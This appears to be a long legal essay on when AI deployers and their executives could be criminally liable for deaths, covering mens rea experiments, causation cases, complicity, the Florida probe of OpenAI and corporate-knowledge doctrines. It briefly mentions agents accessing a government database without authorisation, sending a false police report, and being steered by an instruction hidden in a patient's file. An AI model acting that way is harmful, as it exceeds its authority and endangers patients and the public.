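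Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, ran online experiments with 1,326 Americans. Each story was three sentences long and described a man called John who causes harm, for instance by leaving planks on a bike trail where two cyclists crash. Each of the thirty stories had five versions, and only the middle sentence changed, to show John acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. Each participant read one version of every story, and most rated how much John deserved punishment or blame on a scale from 0 to 9.

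Without any legal definitions, participants punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm less and blameless harm least, as the Model Penal Code assumes. But their punishments for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six they punished recklessness more. Giving participants the Code's definitions hardly helped them distinguish the two.

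A separate group of 201 people had the definitions in front of them and matched each story to a mental state. Guessing would have scored 20%.

| John's mental state | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

The wording may explain part of the confusion. In some of the reckless versions, John realised that the harm was "very likely" or that there was "a good chance" of it, which is close to almost certain. Nine criminal law professors sorted the stories correctly 84% of the time, so it was possible to tell the categories apart, but the professors had far more practice. A follow-up study, *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, including Simons, 2014), found that small changes of wording helped people to recognise recklessness, though knowing and reckless remained the hardest categories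 to tell apart.

Later work is more encouraging about jurors' abilities. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther and Shen, 2018) reports that people with little or no training can apply the Code's hierarchy largely as its drafters expected, but that they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge. *Punishing Risk* (Mott, 2026) presents ten studies in which lay people distinguished between levels of risk and punished higher risks more, whether or not harm followed. Their judgments depended on what they thought the risk-taker knew and valued.

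The choice of charges can affect the answer too. In Mott and Solomon's studies in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had caused harm "knowingly" if they could choose "recklessly" instead. An executive on trial for knowing murder might therefore want the jury to have the option of reckless manslaughter, even though it makes a conviction of some kind more likely.

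For *Modeling guilty minds*, researchers gave 212 people stories about someone carrying contraband and asked them to infer what the person knew. Participants who judged the risk higher generally chose a more serious mental state. But those who chose knowledge rated the risk lower than those who chose recklessness, which suggests that people don't think of knowledge as just awareness of an extreme risk. This fits Simons's distinction, although knowing what is in a package is different from knowing that a patient will die.

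Jurors may also call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 people about an imaginary company chairman who approves a new programme to raise profits and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. Some heard that the chairman had been told the programme would harm the environment, and 82% of them said he harmed it intentionally. The others heard that he had been told it would help, and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference when he told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill, which as a side effect moves them into or out of the line of fire. In that study, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, and 30% said he intentionally took them out of it.

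If the hospital's chief executive had said that he cared only about profits, jurors might react the same way, calling the two deaths intentional and the two lives saved a lucky side effect. The comparison has a limit, because Knobe's chairman knew the harm would happen, whereas a one-in-a-million error rate leaves room for doubt. But jurors hear the case only after a patient has died, and that alone makes them harsher. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews evidence that outcomes affect judgments of blame and punishment much more than judgments of wrongness, and may also change what people think the person had in mind. *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?* describes experiments about an employer who harms an employee. People could tell the employer's possible states of mind apart, but their moral reactions influenced the consequences they assigned more than these distinctions did.

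None of these participants deliberated with other jurors or heard a defence lawyer, and none of the experiments involved an AI agent. Still, the results give a deployer little reason to expect a jury to distinguish statistical knowledge from intent.

### AI leaders who estimate the chance of catastrophe

Some heads of AI companies have publicly warned of a disaster far larger than any dosing error, or estimated its likelihood. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Four American nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) cited the statement in a lawsuit they filed in November 2026. If such a disaster killed people, could a prosecutor use the statement to prove that Amodei was aware of a substantial risk?

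A 25% risk is high enough to be substantial. If an engineer thought a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing and opened it anyway, no court would call the risk insubstantial. Disagreement among experts doesn't matter much, because awareness concerns the defendant's own beliefs. Someone who thinks the 25% estimate has an even chance of being right, and otherwise sees no danger, still believes in a risk of 12.5%. To avoid liability on this ground, a defendant would have to show that he never really believed the figure, perhaps because he meant it as a loose way of saying that he was worried. This explanation is not absurd, because nobody can derive such a number from a record of past disasters, as one can for dosing errors.

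The meaning of the 25% is harder to determine. Amodei was talking about the future of AI as a whole, including what rival companies and governments do with it, and "really, really badly" need not mean that anybody dies. A homicide charge would require awareness that his own company's conduct might kill. Suppose an executive believed that releasing one model would add one chance in 10,000 to the risk of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths. But everyone would die together or not at all, so the chance of at least one death is the same one in 10,000 that each individual faces. Counting the whole population raises the expected number of deaths but doesn't bring the executive any closer to practical certainty of causing one.

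The strongest criminal theory is therefore recklessness, because a court can treat a small risk as substantial if the possible harm is great and the reason for taking the risk is poor. AI companies would say they have a good reason, because if others will build powerful AI anyway, a careful company may reduce the total danger by staying among the leading developers. This could justify the risk for a company that had evidence for it. But not every company can be more careful than its rivals, and a company that relied on this argument would have to show what it did differently.

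Under German law, a court would also have to decide whether the executive came to terms with the deaths. Publicly campaigning for safety rules plainly shows that the executive doesn't want a catastrophe, but that wouldn't settle the question, since the leather-belt robbers didn't want their victim to die either. Serious trust in a good outcome is hard to reconcile with a sincere estimate of 25%. A defence lawyer would probably argue that the fear was too general, because the estimate did not describe any particular way the company's own system would kill.

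The nonprofits avoid most of these problems because their case is civil. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No defendant had responded by 13 November.

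The complaint uses the executives' statements mainly to show that the danger is real. Before quoting any executive, the plaintiffs summarise the companies' warnings and add that "Defendants are not wrong" and that independent experts agree. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They list recent incidents, including an agent that accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

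In a criminal court, these statements would be better evidence of what each speaker believed than of how large the risk is, and they vary widely. Sam Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mentioned "many important concerns" but gave no probability. The warning to investors is more recent and more formal, but companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one describes how much harm an incident could do, not how likely one is.

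The Unfair Competition Law does not require proof that a defendant intended or accepted any harm, so a judge could grant the injunction without deciding what Amodei or Altman had in mind. The plaintiffs must show that the companies' practices cost them money or property, and that those practices break another law or are unfair. A ruling for them would not establish that anyone was reckless, but it could matter in a later criminal case. An executive who carried on after a court had found the danger real would find it much harder to say that he thought the warnings were exaggerated.

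## Whether choices by the agent or its user break the link to the deployer

An executive can take a reckless risk without being guilty of homicide. The prosecution must also prove that he caused the death or was party to someone else's crime. If the hospital's chief executive ran a dangerous agent but a patient died because a nurse hung the wrong bag, he would not have killed that patient, even though he would have been just as reckless.

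With an AI agent, the defence can usually point to something that happened between the launch and the death. If the agent chose an odd dose, or a doctor typed in the wrong weight, the dispute is about causation. If a user deliberately killed someone using the system, the prosecutor may try to treat the company as an accomplice under the law of complicity, which has much stricter rules about the mental state required.

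### What counts as causing a death

Courts first ask whether the person would have died but for the defendant's conduct. If a pharmacist would have caught the fatal dose, the defendant's refusal to hire one meets this test. The test alone is far too broad, since the patient would also have lived if no one had invented the drug.

Courts therefore add a second requirement, and Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) compares several versions. Under the Model Penal Code, the death must fall within the risk that a reckless defendant knew about, or that a negligent one should have known about. If the death came about in an unexpected way, the Code still allows a conviction when the harm was of the same kind and not "too remote or accidental". Some German theories require that conditions of that type generally produce such results. Others require that the harm come from a danger the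 broken rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a driver speeds in the morning and hits a child that afternoon while driving lawfully. Without the earlier speeding, the driver would not have been there at that moment, but the speeding does not count as the cause because speed limits do not exist to make drivers arrive later.

Most of these versions depend on what the defendant could foresee, so a deployer's lawyer will want the court to define the foreseeable event as narrowly as possible.

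### The explosion at the chewing-gum factory

Warner-Lambert made Freshen-Up chewing gum at a plant in New York City. Workers dusted the gum with magnesium stearate, a powder that kept it from sticking to the machines, and the machines cooled it with liquid nitrogen. The powder is normally harmless, but a dense enough cloud of it can explode. In February 1976 the company's insurer warned that the dust had passed that level and recommended an exhaust system and safer electrical equipment. Managers decided instead to modify the machines to run without the powder. By November they had modified only one, and the plant was still using about 500 pounds of powder a day.

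At about 2:30 a.m. on 21 November, while workers were sweeping up dust and blowing it off the pipes, a small explosion at one machine set off a much larger one. Six workers died and more than 40 others were hurt. A grand jury indicted the company and four of its managers and staff for manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide.

In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed all the charges before trial. The judges accepted that the defendants knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk" of explosion, and assumed that it was substantial and unjustifiable. But nobody knew what ignited the dust. It might have been a spark from breaking machine parts. One prosecution expert suggested that the extreme cold had turned air into liquid oxygen, which exploded when a moving part struck it. There was no evidence that any defendant could have foreseen that explosion.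 The court held that the defendants were not criminally liable unless the immediate trigger was foreseeable.

The prosecutors had argued that the company would be guilty whatever set off the dust, even lightning or an intruder's match. The court thought this would make the defendants guarantors of everyone's safety. It compared the case with *People v Kibbe*, in which robbers left a drunk man without shoes or glasses beside a dark, freezing road, where a passing driver hit and killed him. The robbers were guilty of murder because a collision was a foreseeable way for him to die there. The judges thought the case would have been different if an aeroplane making an emergency landing had struck him.

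The comparison is not entirely convincing. An emergency landing is a different danger from cold or traffic, but the gum workers died in the kind of explosion the insurer had warned about. A Massachusetts court took a broader view in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), after a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people. Investigators never established how the fire started, and the owner was in hospital that night. The court still upheld his manslaughter convictions because he had kept the club without usable emergency exits, reasoning that the cause of the fire did not matter. On that reasoning, a company that lets explosive dust build up should not escape liability because the spark was unusual.

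New York judges have continued to disagree about how much prosecutors must prove. In *People v Roth*, a later case about a fatal explosion, a fire investigator testified that he was 99.9% certain the victim's high-pressure washer had caused it. But the majority considered the cause speculative and unforeseeable, while a dissenting judge thought the evidence was enough.

### How specific the foresight of an agent's mistake must be

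Suppose the engineer had warned that the agent sometimes ordered fatal doses, and it then killed a patient with one after mistaking the date on a laboratory report for a potassium level. The defence would compare the warning to the insurer's letter and the misread date to the unknown spark. The prosecution would answer that a fatal dose, unlike the dust, is dangerous without a separate trigger. The prosecution has the better argument, because the engineer warned specifically of fatal doses and one killed the patient.

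A vaguer warning, such as one that autonomous agents can behave unpredictably, would be much weaker evidence because it describes only a broad risk. Gervais and Nay's server trials have the same weakness, since they showed unplanned routes but no danger to life.

Prosecutors would also have to prove what went wrong. An agent's logs may show which documents it read and which dose it ordered, but not why it chose that dose. Even that is more than investigators had after the gum factory explosion in *Warner-Lambert*. If experts offered three explanations and the company could have foreseen only two, a New York court might dismiss the charges, as happened in that case. That would give companies a reason to run agents they do not understand. The Model Penal Code's "same kind of harm" rule is less open to this abuse, because a fatal overdose is the same kind of harm whichever document the agent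 misread.

### The agent's decision and the doctor's decision

Common-law courts usually treat the free, deliberate and informed act of another adult as breaking the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man had chosen to inject the drug.

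An agent also chooses, in the sense that it selects one step over another, but the law does not treat it as a free adult. Courts respect a person's choice partly because they can hold that person responsible for it. They can't do that with software, so treating the agent's decision as breaking the link to the deployer would often leave nobody responsible. An animal is a closer comparison. Marjorie Knoller's dog dragged her across the lobby and attacked without any command, but she was still convicted of murder because of what she knew about the dog.

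This argument removes only one defence. The prosecution still has to show that the fatal decision was foreseeable, and in California it would also have to address the *Reyes* ruling that creating a situation that may or may not turn fatal is not enough.

Although a doctor is a free adult, a careless mistake does not normally break the chain of causation if it is the sort of mistake people make. In *R v Cheshire* (1991), a man shot another, who died two months later from a complication that doctors had negligently missed. The English Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. Likewise, if a tired doctor enters 70 kilograms for a seven-kilogram baby and the agent orders a fatal dose to match, the doctor and the company may both have caused the death, because the company could have expected typing errors and told the agent to question them. If the doctor enters a false weight in order to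 poison the baby, the company would normally not have caused the death in law, because the doctor killed deliberately.

### Bo's account of what programmers control

Bo makes the most detailed attempt to divide these risks, asking when programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons could be guilty of crimes committed with them. She argues that the programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and that preventing it must have been part of the programmer's job, which she calls a "functional obligation". The table compares her view of cars with an invented hospital equivalent.

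| Source of the danger | The programmer of a car | A similar danger in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Badly designed algorithm | May be responsible, for instance if the car can't tell a white lorry from a bright sky | The agent ignores kidney disease when it sets doses |
| Data that other people labelled wrongly | Arguably not responsible | A contractor mislabels the strength of a drug |
| Learning from live data | Depends on whether the programmer could foresee the risk | The agent copies one ward's bad habits |
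| A driver who stops paying attention | Arguably not responsible if the dashboard design was to blame | A doctor stops reading the agent's alerts |
| Hacking | Depends on whether the attack was foreseeable and the programmer should have guarded against it | Someone hides an instruction in a patient's file |
| Wrong information from other vehicles | Not responsible | A laboratory's computer sends a false result |
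| A pedestrian who unforeseeably slips into the road | Not responsible | A visitor unplugs the wrong machine |

Bo argues that programmers keep control of a system after it ships, since they may update it during use. A programmer with a legal duty to prevent a known danger may be guilty for failing to act. The court must then ask whether the missing update would have saved the victim.

Limiting guilt to each person's job is fair to a junior programmer who never saw the training data, but it can leave gaps. The programmer can say that the dashboard was somebody else's responsibility, the dashboard designer can say the same about the braking software, and neither may have known that the combination made the car dangerous. Bo mentions that dividing the work this way makes it harder to identify who is responsible. Her two conditions would protect the hospital's chief executive much less than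 they protect a programmer, because deciding whether anyone checked the doses was part of his job and the engineer had told him about the danger.

She also assumes that programmers did not yet know enough about the reliability of their data and learning methods to owe a duty of care over them, but expects this may change. A programmer in 2026 who has read reports of the same failure in several earlier systems is in a worse legal position than one who was among the first to see it.

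### The drivers in Tempe and Katy

When an automated car has killed someone, American prosecutors have tended to charge the person in the driving seat. In Tempe in March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising Uber's test car when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, who was allegedly streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

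Vasquez's inattention is a poor reason to think Uber did not cause the death. A company that removes the second operator should expect the remaining one to lose concentration. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found failings by both Vasquez and Uber, but according to Bo's chronology it did so in November 2019, eight months after the criminal investigation of Uber had ended. The prosecutors gave no detailed reasons for dropping the investigation, so their decision is weak evidence of what a court would have said about causation. They may have dropped it because it was too hard to prove that anyone at Uber was criminally careless.

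A recent death in Texas is less likely to involve a fault in the software. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. Police arrested the driver, Michael Butler, on a manslaughter charge, which in Texas requires recklessness. According to the arrest affidavit, quoted in Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), Butler told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode while he was making a food delivery, and that he changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". The car reached 73 miles per hour, and nobody touched the brake in the last minute.

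Tesla replied that Butler had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator, and the recovered data support this. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), Butler had engaged the driving system but then pressed the accelerator to 100%. The speed limit was 30 miles per hour, and the road ended at a junction where he had to turn right. These findings are preliminary, and as of July the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

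If the findings hold, they are strong evidence against any claim that the software chose the speed. They don't settle the case against Butler, because a person who presses a pedal while unconscious has not knowingly taken a risk at that moment. Prosecutors would have to show that he was awake, or that he had already ignored a danger, perhaps by continuing to drive when he knew he might pass out. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reported that he had not entered a plea by mid-July. Avila's family has sued Butler and Tesla for negligence, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). A civil court may therefore have to consider whether the car should have let a driver accelerate like that on a residential street, even if no criminal court does.

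The two cases do not show that the law protects manufacturers. Tesla's system requires the driver to remain fully responsible, and Vasquez had been hired to watch the road. In the hospital case, a prosecutor would have no equivalent person to charge, because the company had decided that nobody would check the doses.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University a year earlier. According to Uthmeier's account of the chat logs, reported in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus.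 Court filings listed more than 200 AI messages as evidence in the case against Ikner.

Uthmeier's legal theory is aiding and abetting. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Uthmeier added that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing a murder charge. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that he was also considering charges against OpenAI itself.

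His office subpoenaed three groups of records:

- policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes and cooperating with the police
- organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting
- OpenAI's public statements and interviews about the shooting

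These records could help prosecutors work out who was responsible for handling threats and what the rules were. They are less likely to show that anyone wanted the shooting to happen, which the aiding theory would require.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She also said the company gave the police information about the account after the shooting. The public availability of the answers is more useful as evidence that the company never meant to help than as a defence. It is not a complete defence to aiding a crime, since a getaway driver is guilty even if the robber could have found another ride. In a civil suit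 over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Uthmeier admitted he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He promised to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and said that people should be held accountable if they knew such tragedies might happen and carried on for profit. That describes recklessness, or possibly negligence, better than it describes aiding a murder. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), an article about the state's separate civil case, reported that criminal charges were still only a possibility in late September. Earlier that month, Uthmeier had proposed new criminal penalties, which suggests that he may not want to rely on existing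 law.

### Why helping a criminal usually requires purpose

Every large supplier, such as a phone company or map publisher, has some customers who use its products to commit crimes. If knowing this were enough to make the supplier an accomplice, few ordinary businesses could operate. The usual American rule comes from *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a counterfeiting case. Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about. Florida's standard jury instructions similarly require a conscious intent that the crime take place.

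Just Security illustrates this rule with two prosecutions of companies or their managers. The website Backpage carried advertisements for prostitution. Its staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, and coached customers on how to get around the site's rules. After its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage pursued that business. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others of at least some charges. The main charges were technically for facilitating prostitution directly, but they required a similar intent to promote the crime.

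Prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress, even after it learned that pharmacy owners had been arrested and convicted. But FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. During the trial, the judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt regularly with FedEx and had never told it to stop serving online pharmacies altogether. Prosecutors then dropped the charges without explanation, four days into the trial. The judge dismissed the case, calling FedEx "factually innocent" and saying it had no criminal intent. Because he said this from the bench after prosecutors had given up, the case is more a warning to prosecutors than a binding precedent.

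The US Supreme Court gave companies firmer protection in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The court unanimously rejected the claim because liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and offering a general service and failing to remove terrorists from it did not meet that standard. *Taamneh* was a civil case under an anti-terrorism statute, but a criminal court would probably require at least as much.

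Just Security draws three signs of purpose from these cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company built its business around them. The detail of the chat logs is Florida's best evidence. But Backpage's staff edited advertisements themselves, whereas software wrote the answers to Ikner, and no public evidence shows that an employee read them before the shooting. The other two signs favour OpenAI, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for lawful purposes. Calling the chatbot a person does not help Florida's case either, because a person who answered the same questions without wanting anyone to die would not be an accomplice to murder under Florida law.

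The rule is not universal. New York has a lesser offence of criminal facilitation for someone who believes he is probably helping a person commit a crime. In Germany an accomplice can have conditional intent, so accepting the risk of a crime can be enough for complicity. But the helper must know the main features of the planned crime, and German courts are reluctant to punish suppliers of everyday business services who only thought misuse possible. A German prosecutor would probably have to prove that someone at the company had recognised this particular user as a likely killer.

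### A chatbot that advises and an agent that acts

A prosecutor could try to avoid the purpose requirement by charging manslaughter instead of complicity in murder, arguing that OpenAI's own recklessness caused the deaths. The gunman's decision to shoot would be a serious obstacle, because his act was itself a crime and was much more deliberate than a tired doctor's typing mistake.

Courts have occasionally allowed people to be convicted over deaths that someone else chose to cause. In 2021 fifteen-year-old Ethan Crumbley killed four students at a Michigan school with a pistol his father had bought for him. That morning the school had shown his parents a drawing he had made of a gun and a bleeding body, and they left him in class without mentioning the pistol. The Michigan Court of Appeals let the case go to trial because a jury could find his attack reasonably foreseeable, and in 2024 two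 juries convicted the parents of involuntary manslaughter. The parents knew that their own son was disturbed and had a gun, which is far more specific than a company knowing only that a few of its millions of users may be violent.

The link to the deployer is stronger in a February 2026 shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's posts about gun violence months earlier, and staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited by Michigan Public. The company banned the account, and the user opened another. Employees had a warning about an individual, which makes the attack more foreseeable than the one in Florida. A prosecutor would still have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to report the user and that a report would have prevented the killings.

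The hospital agent case is easier to prosecute under the accepted-risk doctrines because nobody decided to kill the patient. The prosecutor therefore does not have to deal with a murderer's intervening choice or prove that the company shared a murderer's purpose. The prosecutor need only prove that the chief executive knew of the danger and had the mental state required for the charge, and that the fatal dose was a foreseeable result of running the agent unchecked. A chatbot company may be harder to convict, even if its chatbot gave far more alarming answers, when a user made the decision to kill.

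The advantage disappears if a user deliberately uses the agent to kill someone. If a nurse persuaded the hospital agent to give a patient a fatal overdose, intending the patient to die, she would be the murderer and the company would be in OpenAI's position. The answer might be different if the company knew that two nurses had killed patients in the same way and had left the loophole open. A third killing would be much more foreseeable, and prosecutors could compare the company with the Crumbleys, but they would still have to persuade the court that the murderer's free choice did not break the chain of causation.

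## Whose knowledge counts inside a company

In the hospital case so far, the chief executive knew all the relevant facts. In a larger company, three people might each know only some of them. Suppose a tester measured the error rate and filed a report, assuming a pharmacist would catch the errors. An engineer knew that nobody would check the doses, but never saw the report and believed the agent was safe. The chief executive set the launch date and assumed somebody had dealt with safety.

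Together they had enough information to expect about two deaths a year, but none of them knowingly took that risk, so none was reckless. Whether the company was reckless depends on how the law decides what a company knows.

### The sum of what employees know

Under an American federal rule that the Supreme Court approved in 1909, a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee, however junior, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule wouldn't help a prosecutor in the case of the three colleagues, because none of them committed a crime. The prosecutor would need the doctrine of collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them.

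The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that from a single teller by using several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

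The bank argued on appeal that this punished it for poor communication among its staff. The First Circuit replied that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee put the parts together.

The facts support the doctrine less well than the reasoning does, because the jury did not need to piece the bank's knowledge together. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Besides knowledge, the judge required proof that either an employee had wilfully failed to file or the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. If the hospital company had ignored complaints that test results never reached the people who approved launches, a prosecutor could argue that it was just as indifferent. Three honest misunderstandings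 in an otherwise careful company would probably not be enough.

The highest court of Massachusetts refused to add up employees' faults in a manslaughter case, *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010). A nursing-home resident with dementia died when her wheelchair went down the front steps. She was not wearing the electronic bracelet that should have stopped her leaving unnoticed. Prosecutors could not point to one reckless employee, so they combined what several had known and done. The court held that the company could not be guilty unless at least one employee was, a rule that would also clear the hospital company.

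### England's directing mind and senior managers

English law used to make it hard to convict a large company even when someone fairly senior was guilty. Prosecutors had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", and in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972) a supermarket manager did not qualify. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that courts sometimes excluded even chief executives. Manslaughter prosecutions succeeded only against small companies, according to the New Law Journal. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The trial of its operator collapsed because prosecutors could not prove that any directing mind was guilty.

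Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has lowered this obstacle. Since 29 June 2026, an organisation has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how that part is run. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests this could include regional managers and heads of divisions. Good compliance procedures are no defence, and the organisation can be guilty even if the crime was not meant to benefit it.

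Section 250, however, does not combine different people's knowledge. Clyde & Co's *One way or another* (2026) calls it "parasitic" because one senior manager must first have committed an offence. It therefore cannot make the hospital company liable if each of the three colleagues is innocent.

It is also unclear whether section 250 covers gross negligence manslaughter, the most obvious homicide charge. Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) and Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) both say that a company can now be guilty of it through a senior manager. Neither discusses section 20 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which abolished the offence "in its application to corporations" and was still in force in August 2026. A prosecutor would say that "any offence" in the later statute includes this one. The defence would reply that a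 company can't commit an offence that no longer exists for companies. If the chief executive knew of the danger, the prosecutor might avoid the problem by charging reckless manslaughter, which section 20 does not mention.

### Gross management failure instead of awareness

The 2007 Act created a separate offence that does not depend on what any individual knew. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below" what one can reasonably expect of the organisation. The way senior management ran those activities must also be a substantial element in the breach.

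This fits the three colleagues much better. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*, says prosecutors may add together the failings of several people, and that senior management's own failings need not be gross. Prosecutors also need not prove a serious and obvious risk of death, because a company can't foresee anything. The hospital company could not win just by arguing that one error in a million is a small risk. The size of the risk would still matter, since the jury must consider how much danger any breach of safety legislation created. Jurors may also consider attitudes and accepted practices within the company that encouraged the breach or tolerance of it.

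The prosecution would have to show that senior managers were responsible for the gap between the tester and the engineer, and that closing it would have saved the patient. The Crown Prosecution Service warns that a single failure may not be enough, so a company that had launched ten agents without any safety review would be at far greater risk of conviction than one whose review went wrong once.

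The senior-management requirement has limited the Act in practice. The British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant* reports fewer than 30 convictions between 2008 and 2020, almost all of smaller companies. The penalty is a fine, usually between £180,000 and £20 million, and courts can also order a company to fix the problem and publicise its conviction.

### Canada, Australia, Italy and Germany

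| Rule | Whose fault counts | Can a court combine several people's faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 22.1 (negligence) | Staff or contractors whose conduct amounts to the offence, plus senior officers who fell markedly short in preventing it | Yes |
| Canada, section 22.2 (intent or recklessness) | A senior officer who took part, directed others or knowingly failed to stop them, partly to benefit the organisation | No |
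| Australia, federal Criminal Code | The board, a senior manager or a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated the offence | Yes for negligence; otherwise the culture can supply the fault |
| Italy, Decree 231 | A manager or employee who committed a listed offence in the company's interest or to its advantage | No, but the court need not identify the offender |
| Germany, Regulatory Offences Act | A manager who committed an offence or failed to supervise others properly | No |

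Canada adopted its rules after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 men in 1992. The outcome of the hospital case would depend on which section applied. Under section 22.1, a court could combine the tester's and engineer's mistakes and then ask whether the senior officers had fallen far short of proper care, but under section 22.2 it would have to find that one senior officer had the whole guilty state of mind. In the best-known case under section 22.1, Metron Construction pleaded guilty after four workers fell from a collapsing platform in Toronto in 2009, and an appeal court raised its fine from $200,000 to $750,000.

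Australian federal law goes furthest, because a company's fault can be established through its "corporate culture", which includes any attitude, policy or practice in the relevant part of the company. If everyone on the launch team knew that raising safety problems would annoy the chief executive, that culture might establish the company's fault even though nobody knew the error rate. But these provisions apply to federal offences, and the states normally prosecute homicide under their own laws.

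Under Decree 231 of 2001, Italian criminal courts can impose "administrative liability" on companies. This liability covers negligent homicide only where someone broke workplace safety rules, as in the ThyssenKrupp case, where the court fined the company €1 million. A company can defend itself by proving that it had adopted and enforced a suitable system for preventing such offences. A case over a hospital patient's death would probably fail because the patient is not a worker. After a freight train exploded in Viareggio in 2009 and killed 32 people, Italy's highest court cleared the companies of Decree 231 liability because it did not treat the deaths as breaches of workplace safety law.

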